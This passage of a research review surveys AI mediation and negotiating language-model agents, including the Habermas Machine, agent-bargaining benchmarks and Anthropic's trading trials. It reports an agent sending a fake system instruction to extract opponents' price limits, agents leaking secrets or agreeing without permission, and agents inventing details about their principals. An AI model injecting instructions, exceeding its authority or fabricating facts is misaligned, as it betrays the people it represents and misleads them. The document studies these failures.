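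This is a modest win over amateurs, but the machine was much faster and used a language model that was already old when the results came out. Current models could probably write better statements, particularly if developers trained them for the task.

The criticisms also helped. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. The influence of minority opinions rose from 29% in the first statements, roughly in proportion to their numbers, to 36% after the criticisms.

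### Did the groups' views move closer?

Tessler and colleagues also asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position on each issue. They measured group agreement as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger raises the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

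Simply reading other people's opinions didn't have this effect. In another 75 groups, participants rated one another's paragraphs but never saw a group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Groups did seem to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the quality of the statement matters more than whether an AI wrote it.

In discussions that began with a disagreement, the larger side grew more often (29–32% of discussions) than the smaller side (20–26%). Some of the convergence may therefore be people giving way to the majority view. Tessler and colleagues tested one version of this explanation and found that people weren't more likely to join the majority after seeing more statements that favoured it.

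Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and several other respects. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether views in separate groups moved in the same direction. There was some evidence of this on five questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

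These shared shifts are the most encouraging result for the larger hope. If groups that never met each other keep reaching similar conclusions, something other than pressure from their own members is probably moving them. It could be the quality of the arguments, or something all the groups had in common, such as the AI mediator, although Tessler and colleagues found no sign that its statements pushed people one way. People also gave their second answers right after the session, and America in One Room is a good reason not to assume that such changes last.

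### What people agree to when they endorse a statement

On two-thirds of the questions in the main experiments, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. On 60% of them, they said their view hadn't changed, so many people must have endorsed a statement without feeling that it had changed their minds.

This fits the definition of "common ground" in a later paper by some of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). There it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply, which can even be a clear account of what they disagree about. The paper reports no new experiment, but it helps clarify what the earlier ones measured.

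Ines and Paul could both endorse the statement "We care about how animals live, and we respect each other's choices about food," and think it true and well put. But Ines would still think eating meat is wrong, Paul would still want to eat bacon, and their agents would still have to settle who can cook what. Agreeing on a statement is more like agreeing to a deal than sharing values, and it can be even weaker than a deal, because a vague statement doesn't commit anyone to anything.

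Larger groups could make statements vaguer. Tessler and colleagues worry that a system designed to produce statements thousands of people will endorse might produce something short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. For eight billion people, this would take ten rounds. People could check each step, but an unusual opinion would reach the final statement only if every round kept it.

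Other critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a machine designed to maximize consensus may undermine people's freedom to work out their views together. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the system's training data, goal and method of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

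The machine's history supports the second criticism. Tessler and colleagues explain that an earlier version tried several rules for choosing a statement. One gave everyone's satisfaction equal weight, and another counted only the satisfaction of the person who liked the statement least. Somebody had to choose a rule, and the participants' opinions about the voting age provided no basis for choosing one.

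### When the result matters

The participants in America in One Room couldn't change immigration law, and nobody in the Habermas Machine experiments had to live under the statement they endorsed. With so little at stake, they had few reasons to exaggerate or bluff. Tessler and colleagues note that their system assumes people are sincere, and they don't know whether participants would still deliberate in good faith if the result had real political consequences.

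If the machine's statement became the rule for Ines and Paul's kitchen, Paul might write that he can't live without meat every day, hoping to get it four days a week. He might also exaggerate his criticism of the first draft, since revised statements tend to give more weight to dissenters. A loyal agent could work out these tactics for him and would have good reason to use them unless something prevented it.

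The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of ratings, which makes it harder for people to gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies to rankings, and Tessler and colleagues expect that some people would learn to manipulate the system with practice. They recommend tests in which people try to manipulate it.

Bargaining agents would also remove the part of the process that changed people's minds. In all these experiments, the participants read the arguments, and in the deliberative polls they also met people who disagreed with them. Two agents could negotiate a deal without their principals taking part, which would leave the principals' opinions unchanged. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a system that lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, treats the reading and writing that AI mediation still requires of participants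 as a burden to reduce. It is a burden for people who want a quick deal, but the time spent listening may be the most valuable part for anyone who hopes the deal will reflect what people would think after hearing each other out.

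## Simulations of negotiating language-model agents

Researchers who study how agents negotiate on their own usually invent the principals. They write down what each side wants, so they can check whether a deal delivered it, and they can run the same negotiation thousands of times. But an invented principal has no reflective values beyond what someone put in the instructions, so these simulations are much better for testing whether agents reach good deals than whether those deals match what people would value on reflection.

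### How good the deals are

Language models nearly always reach a deal when it would benefit both sides. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both got nothing. The buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, but the seller didn't.

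Liang and Xu compared the agents with the game's theoretical equilibrium, in which each side makes its best offers given its beliefs and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit. However, they took about three rounds, compared with an average of 1.25 in equilibrium. Their instructions included a penalty for delay, and once this is subtracted, they lost about a third of the possible profit.

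Some agents were too willing to agree. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such offers. Mid-strength models did this in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest models never did.

The split of the profit depended heavily on who made the model. When both agents ran on the same model, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Buyers and sellers had the same interests and fallback positions in all three cases, so it's hard to see why an idealized group would care who made the model.

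The cost of waiting that Liang and Xu wrote into each agent's instructions mattered even more, explaining 90% of the variation in the split that their experimental design produced. A principal can choose this number freely, so someone whose rent is due on Friday could tell an agent to bargain as if the money could wait for months. Changing the number is a very easy way to give an agent distorted goals, though the best setting varied with the model and the role.

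Agents do worse when they have to work out a joint plan. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) gave pairs of agents a shared stock of materials and gave each agent private projects that required them. One project might need three wood and two stone and earn 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders simultaneously. If their combined orders exceeded the stock of any material, neither earned anything that round.

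Yao and colleagues ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it saw both sides' projects. In the games with the most conflict, pairs earned 63% of the best possible joint total on average, compared with 18% when they couldn't talk. Even when the two sides' goals were fully compatible, pairs earned only 87%.

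Some of the failures look like forgetfulness. An agent would propose a division, its partner would accept, and the first agent would then order something else. An AI judge found abandoned agreements in 17% of all rounds, and in 42% of the rounds where the orders exceeded the supply. Agents also tended to choose equal splits, which often wasted materials that one side needed more. They rarely took turns getting the better result, although this would have shared the gains over several rounds.

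Private information was only part of the problem. In another 120 games, Yao and colleagues showed a pair of models each other's projects from the start. The pair's earnings rose from 80% to 85% of the best total, but they found the best plan no more often. They also became twice as likely to repeat a poor but workable plan unchanged, perhaps because they had settled on it early and saw nothing left to discuss. Even agents that could prove what their principals wanted might therefore fail to find the best plan.

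Adding more agents also makes trades harder to arrange. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas gave each agent one good and had it want another. Two agents could simply swap, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. If there are 12 agents and wants are random, the agent holding what you want has only a one in 11 chance of wanting what you have. Otherwise, somebody has to arrange a chain of trades.

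A central planner helped slightly, and so did letting agents write IOUs. The agents never used the IOUs as money, although they said it would be a good idea. When Rohit and Imas gave them an exchange with money and prices, every agent got what it wanted.

This is encouraging for the deals Krier has in mind, because his agents mostly pay each other. Bargaining over values would need some equivalent of money, such as points. Ines could earn points by tolerating Paul's bacon and spend them on a stranger's promise to keep hens outdoors. Someone would have to decide how many points each person started with, which is much the same as choosing the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

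### Whose interests the agents serve

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the agents' instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote the instructions instead. Every agent negotiated with every other over a flat rental, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

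Agents instructed to be warm, meaning friendly and sympathetic, reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall because warmth prevented walkouts. But among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to care only about winning, did badly because its partners kept leaving.

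If people copied the instructions that did best, agents would probably become friendlier, much as Millidge expects. But the friendliness might be only a tactic. One successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all else, and then to use everything it had learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal.

The agent that captured the most value for itself, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponent a message disguised as a system instruction. It asked the opponent to list three offers, from its opening bid to its final one, and falsely promised that it wouldn't see the answer. Many agents complied, and their principals might never have learned from the signed deal that the other side had seen their limit.

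*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests for this kind of failure in 1,764 scenarios about matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The agent knows the worst deal its principal would accept, some private facts about the principal, and which steps need the principal's permission. The other side follows a fixed script and uses one of seven tactics, such as false urgency or a very low first offer. To succeed, the agent must reach the right outcome without accepting a deal worse than the principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing anything confidential.

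Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 of the scenarios. Their success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded 92% of the time, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one of the three duties.

The models were worst at keeping secrets. They revealed the principal's limit in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and she got exactly $145. When Liu made the rule-following program reveal the limit in a single sentence added to its messages, its share of the available gain fell from 70% to nothing.

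Acting without consent was a smaller but still common problem. Models agreed to terms or shared a protected document without the required permission in 2–23% of negotiations. In some scenarios the principal became more demanding partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after that point met the old limit but not the new one. An agent bargaining for someone who is still thinking things over would have to handle such changes all the time.

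Liu's models are fairly small, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the best current models would probably do much better. But some of the trouble may come from what developers train and test for. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) points out that tests of helpfulness reward an agent for helping the person it is talking to, who in a negotiation is on the other side. When Liu gave one model Li and Shi's instructions for staying loyal, it broke fewer duties, but its agreement rate fell from 59% to 26%.

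### Rewarding agents for agreeing

Developers can also train models to settle conflicts. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and 1,100 invented dilemmas. For each dilemma they picked one of 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that follows rules strictly and one that improvises. Training then worked like this:

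1. The model plays one persona and a frozen copy of it plays the other. They talk for up to seven turns.
2. A second AI model decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they have, the model writes up the plan, and an AI judge scores it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, the power to act and vitality.
4. If they haven't, the score is zero.
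5. The model repeats the negotiation eight times, and training makes the kinds of dialogue that scored above the group's average more likely.

The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest was already near the maximum by the middle of training, so the model mainly learned to avoid bad results. Another AI judge preferred the trained model's way of resolving conflicts to the original model's in up to 63% of comparisons, and to that of a model trained for Collective Agency without negotiation in up to 73%.

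The reward gives an agent little incentive to hold out. If seven of the eight dialogues end in agreement and score 4, and the eighth fails because one side wouldn't abandon its principle, each agreement counts as +0.38 and the failure as −2.65, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. The score depends on the dilemma and the final plan, and doesn't directly measure how much of either persona's goal survived. If one side gives in completely and the plan still scores 4, the model gets the same reward as for an ingenious compromise with that score.

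That doesn't prove the trained model gives in more. A better plan earns more, and the agents were told to stay true to their own personas while taking account of the other's. But both were also told to pursue Collective Agency, so they were never purely loyal. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement might be "premature compromise" and suggest measuring how well the final plans serve both sides.

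In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One persona's goal is to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other's is to get justice for the prisoner. The trained model's plan is to guide the client toward confessing voluntarily, and the judge rated it above the original model's plan for an anonymous confession. It's a sensible first step, but if the client refused, the two goals would conflict exactly as they did at the start.

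In 10% of Liu's scenarios, the other side will accept no deal that is good enough for the principal, so a faithful agent has to walk away. That agent would receive a reward of zero in *Learning to Negotiate*.

### Arguing about right and wrong

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied models that argue about ethics without representing anybody. They took 1,000 contested posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and judged the post again, for up to four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to agree.

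The pairs agreed immediately on 53–66% of the posts, and after four rounds they still disagreed on only 9–17%. Most of the changes were toward GPT-4.1's verdict. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict 3% of the time and Claude 28%. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the rates were 0.6% and 41%. Because GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict and was much more likely to side with the person telling the story, the debates shifted verdicts in that person's favour.

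When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had the models speak in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most deferential of the three. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. The order of the trolley cases also swayed the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, but here the speaking order could decide which model gave way, and that order is a poor reason to blame one person rather than another.

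The models also began to cite more of the same values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another AI to label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when they never agreed. This is closer to agreement on values than anything in the negotiation experiments. But it's unclear whether the shared values changed a model's verdict, or whether the model switched first and then used its opponent's reasons to justify the new verdict.

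More capable models wouldn't necessarily be more open to argument. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulation of the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*, found that flexibility mattered more than capability in reproducing humanlike persuasion.

Discussion can also shift agents' judgments when they have no disagreement to resolve. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of identical agents discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds and became more willing to harm a few people for the sake of many than the same model was on its own. The explanations psychologists give for a similar shift in human groups didn't fit the models' behaviour. If two loyal agents reached a more utilitarian deal after talking, the change might come from the discussion itself and have little to do with either principal.

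### Conventions nobody chose

Large populations of agents can reach agreement without argument. In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list. If the words match, both agents gain points; otherwise, both lose fewer points than they would have gained. Each agent remembers its recent games, and no reward depends on whether the whole population agrees. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes how these local interactions can still lead everyone to the same word.

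Population structure also affects consensus. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) varied who could play with whom among simulated agents that copied the behaviour of four language models. Some populations can fail to settle even after 100,000 rounds.

Populations can favour one word even when no agent prefers it at the start. This could happen, for example, if agents were slightly quicker to abandon the other word after a failed match. A small group that never changes its word can also replace an established one. Agents that bargained for millions of people could adopt a standard split in the same way, perhaps 60–40 in favour of sellers, because each had learned to expect it from the others. A company might be able to shift that standard if it had enough agents that always insisted on a different split.

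Critics of the original naming experiment argued that the models could have learned about such games from their training data, so their agreement on a word was trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how populations of models behave in a well-known experiment, and that the objection overlooks the collective biases and the tipping points. The reply is reasonable for experiments about conventions, but training is a much bigger problem for experiments about values.

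### Agreement that comes from shared training

Suppose Ines's and Paul's agents run on the same model, and training has biased it toward people eating somewhat less meat. The agents settle on meat only at weekends, which looks like a compromise between Ines and Paul. A real compromise should depend on who the principals are, but the model might have produced the same rule if both had been vegetarians or both had been butchers.

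Copies of the same model often make the same choice even without communicating. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested this with versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. Good players have to be unpredictable, so two independent copies in the first player's role should make the same choice only half the time. When the models reasoned without a random number generator, copies made the same choice at least 83% of the time in almost every case.

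Agents may also fail to represent their principals from the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,200 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as pensions and farming in about 4,000 conversations. With each of the three models they used, only 2–7% of personas changed their values much as they talked. But more than half never expressed the values they were supposed to have. Anyone who measured only how similar the agents were at the end might have mistaken this for persuasion.

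Giving each agent a different model helps test whether agents agree because they share one. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had seven evaluators, each assigned a priority such as security, simplicity or risk-taking, read a debate about child welfare or housing policy and rank three options. Across 120 deliberations, Sela compared groups that ran on one small model with groups that used seven different models. With different models, a measure of how strongly first choices clustered on one option fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing.

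So a third to a half of the apparent agreement seems to have come from using a single model. The evaluators never spoke to one another, so they clearly weren't compromising. But using different models can replace false agreement with false disagreement, since not all of the extra disagreement reflected the priorities the evaluators were meant to represent. Three evaluators shared the same priority, security, and still differed. One kept its reasoning on security, while another often drifted into arguments about performance.

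Groups of different models also seem to benefit more from discussion than copies of one model do. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion improved the estimates of groups of three different models, but three copies of one model did no better than an average of their separate answers. Good deals evidently don't depend on having the same model on both sides either. In the hardest games that Yao and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best total, while pairs of Claudes earned 64% and pairs of GPTs earned 68%.

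Agents that share a model can still fail to reach a deal. All the agents in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran used GPT-4o-mini, yet the overall winner reached agreement in only 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates. People had written instructions that gave their agents goals to bargain for. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) also found disagreement between copies of the same model in joint tasks. Two copies disagreed less often than two different models did, but their disagreements were just as likely to be about strategy.

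Several other controls would help to separate real compromise from shared training:

| Control | What it tests | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Record each agent's position before any talking | Whether there was a disagreement to settle | Atif and colleagues; Sachdeva and van Nuenen |
| Use different models | Whether agreement depends on a shared model | Sela; Yao and colleagues; Liang and Xu; Sachdeva and van Nuenen |
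| Swap the models between the two sides | Whether the deal follows the principals or the models | Liang and Xu |
| Give the other side a fixed script | Whether an agent holds firm against an opponent unlike itself | Liu |
| Compare with agents that can't talk | Whether the conversation added anything | Yao and colleagues |
| Change what the principals want and keep the models | Whether the deal responds to the principals | Liang and Xu, for the cost of waiting |

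When Liang and Xu took two companies' best models and reversed which one was selling, the split moved by 7–18 percentage points. The buyer's and seller's interests had not changed, so the shift came from the models. But changing the cost of waiting also had a large effect, which shows that agents do respond to what their instructions say about the principal.

*Learning to Negotiate* used a single model in both roles, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues list mixed models as future work. The paper's 97% agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the opposed personas found common ground. A stronger experiment would run the same dilemma with several pairs of principals, use different models on each side, swap the models between sides, and check whether the deals followed the principals' values. None of these studies did all of that for a moral conflict.

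Using different models is only a partial control, because their developers train them on much of the same text from the internet and use similar methods to make them polite and helpful. Two companies' models could therefore share a bias that neither company noticed. Outside the laboratory, the problem would be worse if a few companies supplied most people's agents. A billion agents could then settle on the weekend rule for meat because of how those companies trained them, and Ines and Paul would see only that their agents had agreed.

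## Trials in which AI agents acted for real people

Unlike invented principals, real people have preferences that nobody thought to ask about, and they can object to a deal after seeing it. Trials with real people can therefore fail because an agent misjudges its principal, or because agents that know their principals well still produce a poor result together.

### What counts as faithful

Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Language agents as digital representatives in collective decision-making*, define what it means for an agent to represent you faithfully. As *Habermolt* summarizes the definition, the group has to reach the same outcome with the agent as it would have reached with you. Jarrett and colleagues also trained language models to stand in for people in a search for consensus, and found that the models could come close to this standard.

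The definition depends on results, so an agent doesn't have to say what its principal would have said. In the heating example, where the median of 17, 20 and 23 degrees wins, an agent that asked for 26 instead of 23 would still have represented its principal faithfully, because the median would still be 20.

This causes trouble in large groups. Suppose a million people vote through their agents on a new park, and 52% of them want it. One in ten supporters has an agent that votes against the park by mistake, while the opponents' agents make no mistakes. The park gets only 46.8% and loses. Correcting any single vote would still leave it about 32,000 votes short of half, so no agent's mistake changed the outcome for its own principal. Every agent would pass the test if checked individually, even though together they produced the wrong result. Mistakes that all lean the same way, as they might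 if the agents shared a model, do far more damage than mistakes that cancel out.

The definition also includes only the reflection that the process itself would have prompted in you. If you would have lost your temper and accepted a bad deal, a faithful agent should accept it too. But if taking part would have changed your mind, as it did for many people in Dallas, the agent has to predict that change.

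### Opinions written for absent people

*Habermolt* describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a free-text document about the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges this document good enough, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. The user may not know that the deliberation is taking place. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews the user about that topic. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

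Nobody knows what the absent users would have written, so the researchers treated similarity among the opinions in each deliberation as an indirect sign of problems. On their similarity score, identical texts get a 1. Opinions that the agents wrote unaided averaged 0.745, and those written after a topic interview averaged 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

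The agents seem to have partly given the language model's usual answer and attributed it to their users. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747). This fits the earlier worry that models from different companies may agree because of their training. Agents with longer memories, and so more information about their users, wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

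The comparison is suggestive, but it includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, against 766 unaided ones. People who complete an interview about a topic may also have more distinctive views on it. Variety is also a poor measure of faithfulness, since agents that made up opinions at random would produce varied ones too.

A better test would be to ask users whether they would sign what their agents wrote. The site comes close to this, because users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has contributed. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but because so many opinions sound alike, it seems more likely that most people didn't check.

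Even a user who checks can't easily correct every mistake. A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which improves its future opinions, but similar mistakes in past deliberations remain until the user finds them. The more active the agent has been, the more work this takes. The site also can't distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change in the user's mind. This distinction is important for an agent that is supposed to learn its principal's reflective values, because a change of mind may be the best evidence of where the principal's reflection leads.

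### What an agent can learn from a short chat

It is easier to check whether an agent has understood what somebody wants to buy. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would like to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded with one another on the company's messaging system. The employees couldn't intervene or approve deals once trading began, but they had to hand over the goods afterward.

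One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but he had no obvious use for a second one. An agent that relied on revealed preferences could easily make this mistake, because his earlier purchase was strong evidence that he liked the snowboard.

Another employee offered a free day with her dog, and the agents discussing it invented details about their principals' lives. One apologized for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects Claude had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The outing still took place and nobody was harmed, but an agent that makes up a house move could also make up how strongly its principal feels about something, which would be much harder to spot.

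Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns about a person's preferences from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade the book for a better one. Each employee and their agent also ranked the same ten books. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order, where guessing would give 50%.

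Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, which seems fair, but it is still a weak basis for a trade. Suppose two agents swap books, each predicting that its principal will prefer the new one. If each prediction has an independent 61% chance of being right, both people gain in only 37% of swaps. One gains and the other loses in 48%, and both would have preferred to keep their own books in the remaining 15%. The agents would agree just as readily in all three cases. Real agents probably do better when a person strongly prefers one book, since many of the errors may involve books the person likes about equally.

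### Statements that people accept and statements they can use

On the Habermolt site, agents work toward a single group statement on a public question, as the Habermas Machine does. The main difference is that the agents write the candidate statements themselves. An agent can read everyone's opinions and propose a statement if it thinks an important position is missing. Every agent then ranks all the candidates, and the Schulze voting method picks the winner. A statement wins if it beats each of the others in a two-way vote. If no statement does because the results form a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest victory.

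The deliberation has no fixed end. When a new candidate arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents look at it, and then recalculates the winner. It also recalculates when a user edits a ranking. This is convenient for a group whose members are never online together, and the group's position can change when members change their minds, provided they tell their agents.

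The researchers worried that agents would write statements to win votes rather than to represent their users, so they compared this method with nine others on ten of the site's deliberations, using two AI models as judges. For each agent, a judge read the user's profile and opinion and decided whether a statement represented that user better than a baseline an AI model had written in one attempt from the same opinions. The judges also rated how easily a policymaker could act on each statement, on a scale where 1 is a pure principle, 2 a general direction, 4 a commitment that specifies who must do what, and 5 a drafted policy.

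| How the statement was produced | Share preferring it to the baseline (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Ease of acting on it (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank the candidates | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI model writes it (the baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One AI model writes it and is told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The site's own method produced the most representative statements, so letting the same agents write and vote did less harm than the researchers had feared. But the winning statements were vague. *Habermolt* attributes this to a trade-off between broad support and specificity. A statement that suits everyone has to stay close to what they already share, while one that names a deadline or a responsible person will lose some people's support. Ines and Paul might both accept "Our kitchen should respect animals and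 personal choice", but not "No meat from Monday to Friday".

The estimated severity of the trade-off depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 mini rated the specific statements as far less representative of people than the site's own statements, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as almost as representative and about twice as easy to act on. The users could have answered this question themselves, but the judges had to infer their reactions from profiles and opinions that the agents had mostly written. Any mistake the agents made about their users would therefore have affected the test.

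As one remedy, *Habermolt* suggests having an AI model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. The rewriting would then settle most of the real conflict. If everybody in the flat endorsed respect for animals and a model turned this into a ban on weekday meat, the model would have decided what Ines and Paul disagreed about.

### Does deliberating by proxy change anyone's mind?

On the Habermolt site, users are absent for most of the deliberation. Reading the winning statement, or a summary of what their agent contributed, may change some users' minds, but *Habermolt* leaves open whether this happens often enough to matter. When a user's opinion changes, the site provides no way to tell whether the deliberation or something the user read elsewhere caused it.

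A comparison group would help. Researchers could interview users about a topic, show a random half of them the group's statement and the main arguments, and interview everyone again a month later. The earlier deliberative polls give some reason to expect little change, since participants who only received information barely changed their views. Having each agent ask its user to answer the best objection it had heard might work better than a summary, but it would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

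### The stronger model's advantage

Agents acting for employees in Anthropic's office had an easier job and did it well. With no set procedure for bargaining, they made 186 trades from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once with the same employees and goods, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know which version was real or how the versions differed.

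People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. When the same item sold in more than one of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was only $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

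Bargaining theory allows for a gap like this, in which one side gets more because it bargains better, but it doesn't address whether the losing side would notice. The losing side mostly didn't notice here. On a scale where 4 means a deal was fair to both sides, people gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight of the same employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so they could compare everything each model had bought and sold for them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

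Perhaps the employees didn't care about two or three dollars, but they also had no easy way to know what a used bicycle should have cost. Krier relies on competition between providers to keep agents loyal to their users, which works only if people can tell when their agent is doing badly. To judge that, they would need something like an independent record of how other agents did with similar goods.

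Telling an agent to be aggressive made less difference than the choice of model. Sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but in their interviews they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers accounted for those asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect on the sale price. It didn't significantly affect the chance of a sale either, and buyers who asked for aggressive agents paid no less. A small effect could easily go undetected in a trial with 69 people. The prices the principals named do seem to have carried over, and they mattered more than the tone the principals asked for.

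Anthropic repeated the comparison in the book market by running each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, an agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times story, adds that agents told to be tough and unsparing had a slight edge. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted a book lower on their list so that everyone would get one.

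Whether those agents were loyal depends on the people they represented. Many employees would probably accept a slightly worse novel to keep a colleague from getting nothing, and in Aguirre and colleagues' view, a loyal agent should respect that. But the agent would need to know that its own principal felt this way. If it was generous only because Claude tends to be generous, it gave away something that belonged to its principal.

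Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about the participants. This is more encouraging than the result of Yao and colleagues' simulations, where agents missed the best plan even when they could see everything both sides wanted. But swapping books is simpler than dividing up materials for several projects. For simple trades, at least, longer interviews with participants might help more than better bargaining.

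### When people overrule their agents

The employees couldn't interfere with their agents, nor could the people in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition once they had written their instructions. Imas and colleagues (2025) also studied agents that people customize and then leave to negotiate alone. In such experiments, differences between people can affect the deal only through what they tell their agents beforehand. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave people more control and measured how they used it.

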